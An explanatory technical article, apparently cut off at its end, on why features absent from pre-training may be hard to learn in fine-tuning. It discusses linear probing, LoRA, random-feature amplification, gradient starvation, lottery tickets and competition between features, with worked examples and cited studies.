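# Why features that appear only in fine-tuning data are hard for neural networks to learn

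## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs on example data come closer to the desired ones. Developers usually train a network in two stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, on a broad body of data. Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained weights, usually on far less data. It can turn a general image classifier into a classifier of bird species, or a general language model into a chat assistant.

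The selection account holds that a network's random initial weights and pre-training data determine which features it keeps, and that fine-tuning mostly reuses those features. A feature that first appears in the fine-tuning data should therefore be hard to learn. If that is right, removing a dangerous subject from the pre-training data would make it hard for anyone to add it back later. The same difficulty would hinder people who want to adapt a model to material absent from its pre-training data.

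### Features, representations and ways to fine-tune

An image classifier might learn in pre-training to name the shape in a picture, and then have to learn in fine-tuning to name the texture of the shape's surface. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built a dataset that suits this example, in which each picture shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently of the label.

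A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally and that later layers can use. Stripes are a property of a picture whether or not any network processes it. They become a feature when some pattern of activity inside the network tracks them, in a single unit or spread over many. The representation is the set of features the network computes for an input, and researchers read it from the activations of a layer, meaning the numbers its units put out. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, write a network as

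$$f(x) = \gamma^\top \varphi(x; \theta)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\varphi(x;\theta)$ is the list of activations that reaches the final layer, $\theta$ stands for all the weights that produce those activations, and $\gamma$ for the weights of the final linear classifier. A change in $\gamma$ alone can only reweight what is already in $\varphi$. A new feature requires a change in $\theta$.

Random initialisation means the random weights a network has before any training. The activations of such a network already carry some information about its input. Hermann and Lampinen measured this by freezing the weights of untrained networks and training a linear classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict shape, texture or colour from the activations. The probes beat chance on all three properties. The researchers also used pictures of large letters built from small copies of another letter.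 Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

A probe that finds some texture information in a shape classifier proves little unless we compare its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network of the same design. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training networks to classify shape made texture harder to decode than it was at random initialisation, though probes still beat chance.

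Forms of fine-tuning differ in what they allow the network to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, $\theta$ and $\gamma$ alike, usually with one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for all layers. Linear probing, when used to adapt a network and not just to inspect it, freezes $\theta$ and trains a new $\gamma$. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that linear probing cannot learn a task that needs a new feature. A failed probe is therefore evidence that texture is missing from the representation, but it doesn't show how hard texture would be to learn once $\theta$ can change.

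Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, sits between the two. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction, so that the layer uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction has rank at most $r$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with $r = 8$, the correction has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, propose sparse corrections as an alternative without this constraint on rank. The constraint may not prevent LoRA from learning a single new feature, because the incoming weights of one unit form one row of $W$, and a correction confined to one row has rank one. Boursier and Flammarion accordingly note that LoRA could solve their test task, in which the network lacks exactly one feature.

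### Four cases that look alike

A network may do badly on textures after pre-training on shapes for quite different reasons.

- The feature is absent: the pre-training data gave no reason to learn it. Perhaps all the pictures were plain silhouettes, or textures varied but had nothing to do with the labels.
- The network dropped the feature, although it was useful in the pre-training data. Every triangle was striped and every circle dotted, either property would have given the right answer, and the network kept shape.
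- Later training suppressed the feature. The network once named textures correctly, and a further round of training on shapes hid that ability without removing the feature.
- The features are all there and the task combines them in a new way, for example by asking for striped triangles when the network already represents both stripes and triangles.

The selection account makes its distinctive prediction about the absent feature, but much of the evidence that people cite for it comes from the other cases. Yang, Zhang and Bottou, for instance, describe a bottleneck in which pre-training discards features that later tasks need. They assume that the pre-training data include the target task, so their theory is about dropped features. Hermann and Lampinen produced a small example of this dropping when they made shape and texture predict the label equally well. After training, shape was far easier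 to decode than texture, and in one layer of AlexNet texture was less decodable than before training.

Fine-tuning can suppress a feature without erasing it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) studies classifiers that learn many classes and are then fine-tuned on only some of them. Their accuracy on the remaining classes falls drastically, even though the features for those classes may survive. In a toy demonstration, a small network learned four classes and was then fine-tuned on two. The activations for the other two classes shifted along with those of their nearest neighbours but stayed quite distinguishable. Recovering a feature from that state is much easier than learning one from scratch.

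New combinations of old features are harder to distinguish from new features. Let $x_1 = 1$ when the picture shows a triangle and $x_2 = 1$ when it has stripes, and suppose the final classifier receives only these two numbers. The rule $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ picks out striped triangles, so a new $\gamma$ is enough. But suppose the task is to detect "a triangle or stripes, but not both". A linear rule $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 > b$ would need $a_1 > b$ and $a_2 > b$ to accept each property alone, and $b \geq 0$ to reject a picture with neither. Then $a_1 + a_2 > b$, so the rule wrongly accepts striped triangles. The network needs a hidden unit that computes the combination, and by the definition above this unit carries a new feature, even though it is built from old ones. Whether fine-tuning has "only recombined" features therefore depends partly on which layer we examine.

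Linear probes on the pre-trained network can detect a suppressed feature or the ingredients of a new combination, but they cannot distinguish an absent feature from a dropped one, because both leave little to read out. Telling those two apart requires knowing the pre-training data. When a model was trained on a large part of the web, nobody can be sure that a given feature had no use there, so clean tests need synthetic data or a model whose developers deliberately removed a subject from the pre-training data. Boursier and Flammarion ensure that a feature is absent by using a target that depends on $m+1$ features and an idealised pre-training that supplies only $m$ of them.

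### What "hard" can mean

"Hard" could mean that the network needs more examples to learn the feature, needs more training steps, or ends up with a worse result however long it trains. A network can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

All of them need a from-scratch baseline, which is a network of the same design that starts from random weights and trains only on the target data. Suppose the shape classifier reaches only 60% on textures after fine-tuning. Pre-training may be the cause, but there may also be too little texture data for any network to learn from, or texture may be hard for this design to learn. The last explanation is plausible because texture was the least decodable of the three properties in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks.

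Researchers can measure the need for examples by varying the number of fine-tuning pictures and comparing how many each network requires to reach the same test accuracy. Boursier and Flammarion's theory describes a case where a pre-trained network needs fewer examples even though a feature was absent from its pre-training data. With inputs of $d$ dimensions, their fine-tuning method needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, however many features the network already has. Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch takes at least on the order of $md$ examples. In their experiment $m$ was 20, so the gap would be roughly twentyfold, ignoring constants.

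That saving comes from the 20 old features, which the new task also uses, so it would be small for a task that depends on texture alone. Isolating the effect of a feature's absence from pre-training requires a second control besides the from-scratch baseline, a network whose pre-training included the feature. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, make this kind of comparison in a simplified linear network where every input dimension has its own weights. They hold the expected number of relevant dimensions fixed, let the target task share either all or none of them with pre-training, and plot the error against the number of fine-tuning examples. A network pre-trained without the feature could easily beat the from-scratch baseline and still do worse than this control. In that case, leaving the feature out of pre-training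 would have hurt performance, even though pre-training itself did no harm.

Comparing networks by the number of training steps they need is fair only if they all train on the same examples and the learning rate is tuned separately for each. Developers often fine-tune with a lower learning rate than they used in pre-training, so slow progress may result from the small steps rather than the missing feature. Slower methods can also generalise better. Boursier and Flammarion tried several fine-tuning methods on the same 4,000 examples, and the two that generalised best needed substantially more passes through the data than the others to reach their best performance. One trained the hidden layer much more slowly, and the other penalised moving the hidden weights away from their pre-trained values.

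For the final result, both networks train on the same data until their accuracy on unseen test data stops improving. Training accuracy can't replace test accuracy in this comparison, because in that experiment every method except linear probing eventually fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test errors differed widely.

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), an early and careful comparison of this kind, found that pre-training helped. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves of about 645,000 pictures each. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied its lower layers into a new network with random weights in the upper layers, and trained the whole new network on the other half. Averaged over different numbers of copied layers, these networks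 beat the from-scratch baseline by 1.6%. Networks that started with layers trained on their own half, and trained just as long, did not show this gain, so longer training did not explain it.

This counts against the general claim that pre-training makes a network worse at learning new data. It is less relevant to features absent from pre-training, because the two halves of ImageNet probably share most of their useful features. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabby to cheetah, and a random split puts six or seven of them in each half.

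The amount of data used to train the baseline also matters. Yang, Zhang and Bottou compare the pre-trained network with one trained directly on unlimited target data, which is a fair test of whether pre-training captured everything the task needs. But someone with 500 texture pictures has to choose between fine-tuning on them and training from scratch on them. Fine-tuning can be the better choice even if the pre-trained network does worse than one trained on unlimited data.

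### Where the account comes from

The selection account does not appear to have a single author. The closest work to its claim about fine-tuning is *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023), which describes a "nested feature selection" regime where fine-tuning relies on a small subset of the features from pre-training. This is one of several regimes, and rescaling the weights after pre-training can induce it, so it does not describe all fine-tuning. *Features Are Fate* gives a related theorem that transfer outperforms training from scratch when the pre-trained features represent the target task well. The theorem does not cover cases where they don't.

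Other work suggests that fine-tuning finds existing capabilities more than it creates new ones. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* reports, from synthetic experiments, that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. *Neural Thickets*, a 2026 conference paper, adapts models through a selection method that samples many weight settings at random near the pre-trained weights, keeps the best few for the task and combines them. The paper finds that weight settings specialized for particular tasks are common around large, well-trained models and rare around small or insufficiently trained ones.

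The part about random initialisation draws heavily on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* says Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. It also draws on a popular reading of that hypothesis, in which training picks out useful circuits that the random network already contains. The forum post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* describes this as plausible for edge detectors but implausible for anything as elaborate as a dog detector. That debate was about training from random weights, and extending it to fine-tuning is a further inference.

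## How does random initialisation influence which features a network learns?

A network's random initial weights can affect which of several useful features it learns, even if none of its units starts out as a useful detector. By chance, some units respond slightly more strongly to a useful feature than others do, and training strengthens those responses. Once the strengthened units produce the right answers, little error remains to train the other units.

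### How training amplifies a chance correlation

A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The most common activation function, the ReLU, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Write the unit's weights as a vector $w$, and suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction $v$ of length one in the input space. The initial overlap between the unit and the feature is then

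$$\frac{\langle w, v\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

before training. With $d$ input dimensions and random weights, this number averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ that is 0.01, far too weak for the unit to serve as a detector. But it is almost never exactly zero, and about half of all units lean the right way.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, proved that such weak overlaps can be enough. Their data form four clusters, centred at $\pm v_1$ and $\pm v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular. Points near $\pm v_1$ have the label $+1$ and points near $\pm v_2$ have the label $-1$. This is an XOR problem, like the rule "a triangle or stripes, but not both", and no linear classifier does better than guessing on it. The theorem holds even if an adversary corrupts a small constant fraction of the labels.

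The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units. Half of them raise the output and half lower it, with fixed output weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, so training changes only the incoming weights. Four units would be enough in principle, one for each cluster. Take a unit that raises the output and happens to lean slightly towards $v_1$:

1. At the start its overlap with $v_1$ is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The scatter of the points within a cluster shifts the unit's input by about as much, so the unit is active on only a modest majority of the points around $v_1$, and on a minority of those around $-v_1$.
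2. A gradient step adds to $w$ a small multiple of each input on which the unit is active, with a plus sign for the label $+1$ and a minus sign for $-1$. Because more of the active points come from $v_1$ than from $-v_1$, their contributions don't cancel, and the sum has a component along $v_1$.
3. The initial weights are tiny and the learning rate is large, so this one step outweighs them. The overlap jumps from order $1/\sqrt{d}$ to a constant that does not shrink as $d$ grows.
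4. The unit is now active on every training point around $v_1$ and on none around $-v_1$. Further steps lengthen $w$ along $v_1$, while its component along $v_2$ stays small.

After a fixed number of steps, the network classifies every clean training point correctly. Its test error exceeds the share of corrupted labels by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

If the same unit had leaned towards $-v_1$ at initialisation, it would have become a detector for that cluster instead. Random initialisation therefore determines which unit detects which cluster, but the network learns all four clusters regardless, because nearly a quarter of the units start with a useful lean towards each one. The theorem requires only a moderate number of units for this.

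The proof covers only two-layer networks with a fixed second layer, small initial weights, a large learning rate and early stopping. Early stopping can also matter in practice. When Frei and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels and kept training, test accuracy fell once the network began to fit the flipped labels, though only when the examples far outnumbered the dimensions. The theorem does describe feature learning, because the hidden activations change by an amount at least comparable to their original size. This rules out the lazy regime, where the features stay almost fixed.

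### A race between two features

Chance has more influence when a network can use either of two features for the same task. Suppose that either wheels or headlights are enough to identify a car, and that a network initially responds slightly more strongly to wheels. A small calculation shows how far that advantage can grow.

Let $u$ be the strength of a unit's response to one feature. Suppose the unit's output for weak responses is $u^3/3$, so that weak responses barely register. Gradient descent then increases $u$ at a rate equal to the slope of this curve, $u^2$, times the remaining error $g$, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

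$$\frac{du}{dt} = g\,u^2$$

With many classes, $g$ is close to 1 at the start of training. Setting it to 1 gives $du/dt = u^2$, with the solution

$$\frac{1}{u(t)} = \frac{1}{u(0)} - t$$

Let wheels start at 0.011 and headlights at 0.010.

| Time | Wheels | Headlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 0.092 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| 88 | 0.344 | 0.083 | 4.1 |
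| 89.9 | 1.000 | 0.099 | 10.1 |

A 10% head start has grown into a tenfold lead, with most of the growth at the very end. A head start of this size would not be unusual. In 100,000 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random units has an overlap of about 0.010 with any given direction, and this best overlap typically differs by about 10% between two directions.

The outcome depends on strong responses growing disproportionately faster than weak ones. Under $du/dt = u$, both features would grow exponentially and their ratio would stay at 1.1. If both grew at the same constant rate, as with active ReLU units that have fixed output weights and a constant error, the difference between them would stay at 0.001 and their ratio would shrink towards 1.

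Headlights stall because $g$ falls once the network recognises cars by their wheels. Pictures that show both features then produce almost no error, which leaves little gradient to strengthen the response to headlights. The head start alone would not have this effect, even with accelerating growth. If $g$ stayed at 1, headlights would reach full strength at time 99, only about 9 units after wheels. If $g$ dropped to 0.01 and stayed there, they would need about 909 more units. In practice $g$ keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training may well end before headlights reach full strength.

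### Why one network misses half the views

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proved that this kind of race between features can leave a trained network without some of the features in its training data. They call the data "multi-view" because most examples can be classified using any of several features.

In their introductory example, each class has two features. For cars, these could be wheels and headlights, with 80% of the pictures showing both, 10% only wheels and 10% only headlights. Before training, headlights are useful in 90% of the car pictures. Once the network has learned wheels, only the 10% without wheels still produce much error, so the training signal for headlights is nine times weaker.

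The network still has to fit those remaining pictures, but it can do so without learning headlights. Each picture contains random noise that no other picture shares, and the network can memorise the label that goes with each noise pattern. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training data but only 90% on new pictures, because the memorised noise does not help it classify them.

The theorem concerns a large number of classes, $k$, each with two features that point in perpendicular directions. Each picture consists of many patches. A few contain the features of its class, and the rest contain noise and faint traces of features from other classes. A fraction $\mu$ of the pictures are "single-view", with one of the two class features nearly missing. The network has two layers and an activation function that is a power curve for small inputs and a straight line for large ones. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly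 use the fourth power, but the result also holds for the third, which gives the $u^2$ growth in the race above.

In the main version of the theorem, the training set contains about $k^{1.2}$ single-view pictures, or $k^{0.2}$ per class. With 1,000 classes, that would be about four per class, and only about two of them would lack the feature the network has already learned. Two pictures are easy to memorise, so they provide little pressure to learn a general feature. These numbers only indicate the scale, because the theorem holds for sufficiently large $k$.

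For almost every class, the random initial weights alone determine which of the two features the network learns. The trained network misclassifies single-view pictures that show only the feature it did not learn, which are about half of all single-view pictures. Its test error is between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, although its training accuracy is perfect.

Networks that start from different random weights miss different features. When Allen-Zhu and Li average the outputs of a modest number of these networks, the error falls to at most $0.01\mu$ in their summary of the result and at most $0.001\mu$ in the formal theorem. They also prove that a single network can reach the same low error if it learns to match the averaged outputs instead of the original labels. A single network therefore has enough capacity for both features, but when trained on the original labels it misses one because the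 error that would have trained that feature disappears too soon.

The theorem doesn't require the two features to be equally prominent, only that their strengths be of the same order. Even if wheels are somewhat more conspicuous than headlights in every picture, a network can still learn headlights instead if its random initialisation favours them. In other cases, a network's design can put a feature at a disadvantage whatever the initialisation, as it may have done with texture in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

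Experiments on real pictures fit the theory. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Their test accuracies were almost the same, with a mean of 71.66% and a standard deviation of 0.43 points, but averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.85%. Training all ten together as one large network reached only 68.88%, so size does not explain the gain. In heat maps for pictures of cars, different copies appeared to rely on different parts of the car.

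Another experiment tested whether classes in real data can be recognised from different sets of features. The researchers froze the lower part of a trained network and trained new upper layers on its activations. A ResNet-28-2 reached 76.09% accuracy with all the channels of those activations and 70.84% with only an eighth of them. Averaging eight networks that each received a different eighth gave 78.75%, close to the 80.33% from averaging eight networks that received all the channels. The classes are evidently recognisable from different sets of features. Averaging brought almost no benefit on artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, which lacked this structure.

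These experiments support the idea that networks with the same design and data can come to rely on different features. They are weaker evidence that initial overlap is the cause, because a random seed sets both the initial weights and the randomness during training, such as the order of the examples. The experiments did not separate the two.

The features in the theorem are also dropped features, since they were useful in the training data from the beginning. The same mechanism applies to an absent feature only if the features from pre-training already predict the labels in the fine-tuning data, because they can then remove the error before the network learns anything new. Otherwise the error remains, and training still pushes the network to learn the absent feature or memorise the examples.

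### Lottery tickets and precursor locations

The lottery ticket hypothesis is an earlier form of the idea that good initial weights matter. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the weights that had ended up smallest, reset the rest to their original random values and trained this sparse network again. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, a network with 21.1% of the weights learned faster than the full network and became more accurate. With 3.6% of the weights, it did about as well as the full network. They called such a sparse network a winning ticket.

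This result shows that the large network contains a good sparse network that can learn by itself, but not that ordinary training of the large network works by finding and strengthening it. Resetting the weights to values from slightly later in training also often works better than resetting them to their initial values. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, regard this as weakening the view that everything depends on initialisation.

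Bebchuk and Shavit wanted to know what a winning ticket preserves. In most networks, nobody knows in advance what the features will look like, so they trained small networks on logical formulas made of clauses, each containing four yes-or-no variables. A clause is true when all four of its variables are true, and the formula is true when at least one clause is true.

A location is a combination of one hidden unit and one clause, described by how strongly each of the clause's four variables drives the unit. Training produces recognisable patterns in the signs of these four values at some locations. In a unit that raises the output, the useful pattern is four positive signs, because the unit then responds most when all four variables are true. In a unit that lowers the output, it is one positive and three negative signs. A location's distance from a finished pattern is the number of signs that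 are wrong or too weak to count, and a location is "near" if this distance is at most one.

In a fully connected network with 32 hidden units, 59.4% of the locations that ended up with a finished pattern were near one before training, compared with 38.9% of all locations. Bebchuk and Shavit describe the near locations as precursors, which training either completes or rejects. Starting near a pattern raises the chance of finishing one, but about four in ten finished patterns began further away. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that starting close is necessary, at least if "close" means one wrong sign.

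Rejection was more common in units where many locations were near a useful pattern. Such a unit would have to represent several clauses at once, and their signals would interfere. This competition for space in a unit differs from the competition between wheels and headlights, which was for the remaining error.

A comparison of sparse networks gives more evidence that the location of precursors matters. Bebchuk and Shavit made two sparse networks by removing half the first-layer weights, in one case at random and in the other by using a trained network to choose which weights to keep. They then trained both from the original random values. Before training, about 37% of all locations in each network were near a useful pattern. Among the locations that later held finished patterns, that initial share was 69.3% with the chosen weights and 54.6% with the random selection. The network with the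 chosen weights also reached higher test accuracy, 76.7% against 73.6%. Because the choice relied on a network that had already learned the task, these results don't show that anyone could have identified which weights to keep from the random values alone.

The exact starting weights also matter less than the word "ticket" suggests. After retraining, the pattern for a clause often appeared in a different unit than before. In networks with 128 or 256 hidden units, several rules for choosing weights all led to nearly perfect accuracy. A network with more units is more likely to have one with suitable starting weights for each clause. Similarly, in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, many units started out partly aligned with each cluster.

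### Could a random network contain a dog detector?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that a network contains a dog detector before training. He argues that there are far too many possible functions for any network to contain a unit for each. Even eight yes-or-no inputs allow $2^{256}$ possible functions, or about $10^{77}$. Useful functions may be somewhat more likely to occur than arbitrary ones, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make a dog detector at initialisation plausible.

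One reply is that a network contains vastly more subnetworks than units, and some of these may detect dogs when all other connections are deleted. Wentworth answers that deleting those connections changes what the remaining units compute. In the intact network, those units need not respond to dogs at all, and if they don't, the gradient would not be expected to strengthen them.

An example from Bebchuk and Shavit shows how much deleting weights can contribute to a network's accuracy. In one run, the fully trained network was 97.8% accurate. They then kept only the quarter of the first-layer weights that were largest after training and reset them to their random starting values. This network was 85.6% accurate before any retraining. Its weights were random, but the choice of which to keep carried information from the trained network.

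Wentworth's objection also limits how far the precursor result can extend. With four random signs, 5 of the 16 possible patterns have at most one error relative to the all-positive pattern, so near matches are common by chance. For a feature that depends on 40 signs, the chance of a match this close is about 4 in 100 billion, which is too low for any realistic number of units to make one likely.

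This counting argument does not apply to weak initial overlap, which is much more likely to arise by chance than a near-complete match. Among 1,000 random units, the best would agree with about 30 of the 40 signs. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a typical overlap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, while the chance of a near-complete match shrinks exponentially. The theorem on XOR-like data shows that training can build a detector from units that initially align only slightly with the feature.

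But this works only if the feature corresponds to a direction in the input to some layer. No single direction in pixel space separates pictures of dogs from other pictures, because a dog can be black or white, near or far, on the left or the right. The overlap between a random unit and "dog" could therefore be extremely small. In the race above, the time a feature needs to reach full strength is roughly one divided by its starting strength, so a feature that starts at 0.01 needs about 100 units of time, while one that starts at one billionth needs about a billion.

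The geometry of the data can make even simple features harder to learn. In the clusters that Frei and colleagues study, the points vary far more along the two useful directions than along any other. They compare these clusters with an XOR problem where each input is a list of $d$ random plus and minus ones and the label depends on two of them, so the useful directions don't stand out. Earlier guarantees for that problem bound the error by order $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/n}$. With 10,000 dimensions and ignoring constants, the same error bound would require 10,000 times as many examples.

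A deep network may still learn to detect dogs in stages. Its lower layers can learn edges and textures, and later layers can combine these into ears and fur. In the space of those features, "dog" may be a direction that some units already overlap with slightly. This is a plausible extension of amplification, but Frei and colleagues proved their result only for a single hidden layer and leave deeper networks as an open question.

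If the extension holds, fine-tuning depends on the overlap that exists after pre-training, when the lower layers have already changed. An absent feature could be fairly easy to learn if it is a simple direction in the pre-trained representation and some units remain free to respond to it. It would be much harder to learn if its component features were also missing, because the network would have to learn those first.

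## Why does pre-training drop some features that its own data contain?

As in the example of wheels and headlights, once a network can predict most of the labels from one feature, little error remains to train a second. The network may then finish pre-training without learning the second feature, even though the data contained it and a later task depends on it.

### How one feature starves another

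Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let $m$ be the network's output times the correct label, so that a large positive $m$ means a confident correct answer. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its gradient with respect to $m$ has the size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

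and every weight update from that example is proportional to this number. It is 0.5 at $m=0$, 0.018 at $m=4$ and 0.0009 at $m=7$. Suppose a network learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the background, and this alone brings $m$ to 4 on most pictures. Those pictures then push the network towards learning the shape of the bird about 28 times less strongly than they did at the start.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It analyzes a class in which one feature appears in every example and another appears in only some. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one has already reduced the error.

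Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strengths. They work in the lazy regime, where the outputs on the training examples are $\hat{y} = \Phi\theta$, with $\theta$ the weights and $\Phi$ a fixed matrix. They multiply each row of $\Phi$ by the label of its example, split the result into perpendicular directions by a singular value decomposition, and treat each direction as a feature. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, its singular value, and $z_j$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

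$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

where the star marks the value at the end of training. This means that strengthening feature 1 leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature 2, although feature 2 itself has not changed. They prove that this happens for two features with $s_1 > s_2$ if the examples mix the two slightly and the network trains on cross-entropy with a little weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a squared-error loss, a linearised network learns each direction independently.

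The theorem is narrower than the name suggests. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it shows a weaker response at the end of training but does not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way. The theorem also assumes the lazy regime, in which the features are fixed in advance. It establishes that a network can underuse a weak feature, but not that the feature disappears from the representation, where a linear probe might still recover it.

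In one of the experiments outside the lazy regime, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two groups of points in the plane. When a slight shift of the points made it just possible to separate the groups with a straight line, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$. This discourages extreme confidence, so some error remains to train other features. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Digit shape could predict at most 75% of the labels in either set, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% with standard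 training to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale images. They chose the penalty's strength with access to the test images, so the result shows that the network could learn shape, but doesn't show that the right strength could have been chosen beforehand.

Starvation can also help. If the dominant feature works on new data too, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

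*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, the networks behind language models, and argues that syntax dominates the gradient and slows the learning of meaning. Its derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic function, in which progress along one direction does not shrink the gradient along another. The derivation therefore explains why a network learns meaning later than syntax, but not why it would stop learning meaning. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) takes competition between features as established and examines how its outcome varies with the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

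### When the easier feature wins

Hermann and Lampinen showed the same kind of competition in controlled data in 2020. When two features predicted the label equally well, their networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This ranking matched how well linear probes could decode the three properties before training, which fits the idea that a feature's advantage at random initialisation determines which one the network favours.

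They also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature, which requires an XOR computation. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. The network already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label in only 80% of the examples.

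A linear probe could reliably read the hard feature only in networks that were using it, and non-linear decoders did little better. Probes could still recover individual input values with about 80% accuracy, so the network had partly kept the values needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined them. This is close to a dropped feature, although the network was small and had only 256 training examples.

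Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, came to the more optimistic conclusion that a network can learn a harder feature even when its final layer doesn't use it. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, and in one version the digit matched the label in every training image. A network trained on that version scored 0% on its worst group of test images, where the digit didn't match the label. Yet a linear probe on its frozen activations identified the clothing with high accuracy.

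The probes did much worse when the bottom half showed a car or a truck and the digit was perfectly reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the harder feature remains decodable if the easy one is less than perfectly reliable, or if the two are similar enough in complexity. Hermann and Lampinen's binary inputs are an exception, since the hard feature was missing even though the easy one was far from perfectly reliable.

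A network can also learn a feature but represent it weakly. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features at once. Even after a network had learned all of them, its activations reflected some far more strongly than others, depending on the features' complexity, their frequency in the data and the order in which the network learned them. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training on the hard feature first narrows but does not close the gap between hard and easy features.

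### A mixture that keeps one feature of two

Starvation slows the learning of a feature, but more data or time might make up for that. Yang and colleagues constructed a case where unlimited pre-training data would not help. Their network can compute only two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. The four tasks share the same four points but weight them differently. The last column below shows one possible pre-training mixture, which draws 40%, 10%, 30% and 20% of its examples from tasks 1 to 4.

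| $(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)$ | Label | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1, 0)$ | $+1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.325 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $+1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.175 |
| $(0, +1)$ | $-1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.275 |
| $(0, -1)$ | $-1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.225 |

Each task is easy by itself. In task 1, positive examples have $\varphi_1 = 1$ and negative ones have $\varphi_1 = 0$, so the rule "positive if $\varphi_1 > 0.5$" classifies every example correctly. The rule for task 2 is "positive if $\varphi_1 < -0.5$". Tasks 3 and 4 have equally simple rules based on $\varphi_2$.

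In the mixture, the four points form an XOR pattern, like the rule "a triangle or stripes, but not both", so no linear rule can classify all of them correctly. The most accurate linear classifier misclassifies only the point with the least weight, which in this mixture is $(-1,0)$. The rule "positive if $\varphi_1 > 0.5$" classifies the other three correctly, for an accuracy of 82.5%. This rule doesn't use $\varphi_2$, so a network that keeps as few features as possible keeps only $\varphi_1$. If the point with the least weight were one of the negative ones, the network would keep $\varphi_2$ instead.

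If we freeze the network and train a linear probe on $\varphi_1$ for each task, the probe solves tasks 1 and 2. In task 3, the negative examples lie at $\varphi_1 = 0$, between positive examples at $-1$ and $+1$, so no single threshold can separate them. The best probe on $\varphi_1$ reaches 75% accuracy, while a probe on $\varphi_2$ would have reached 100%. The probe fails on task 4 in the same way.

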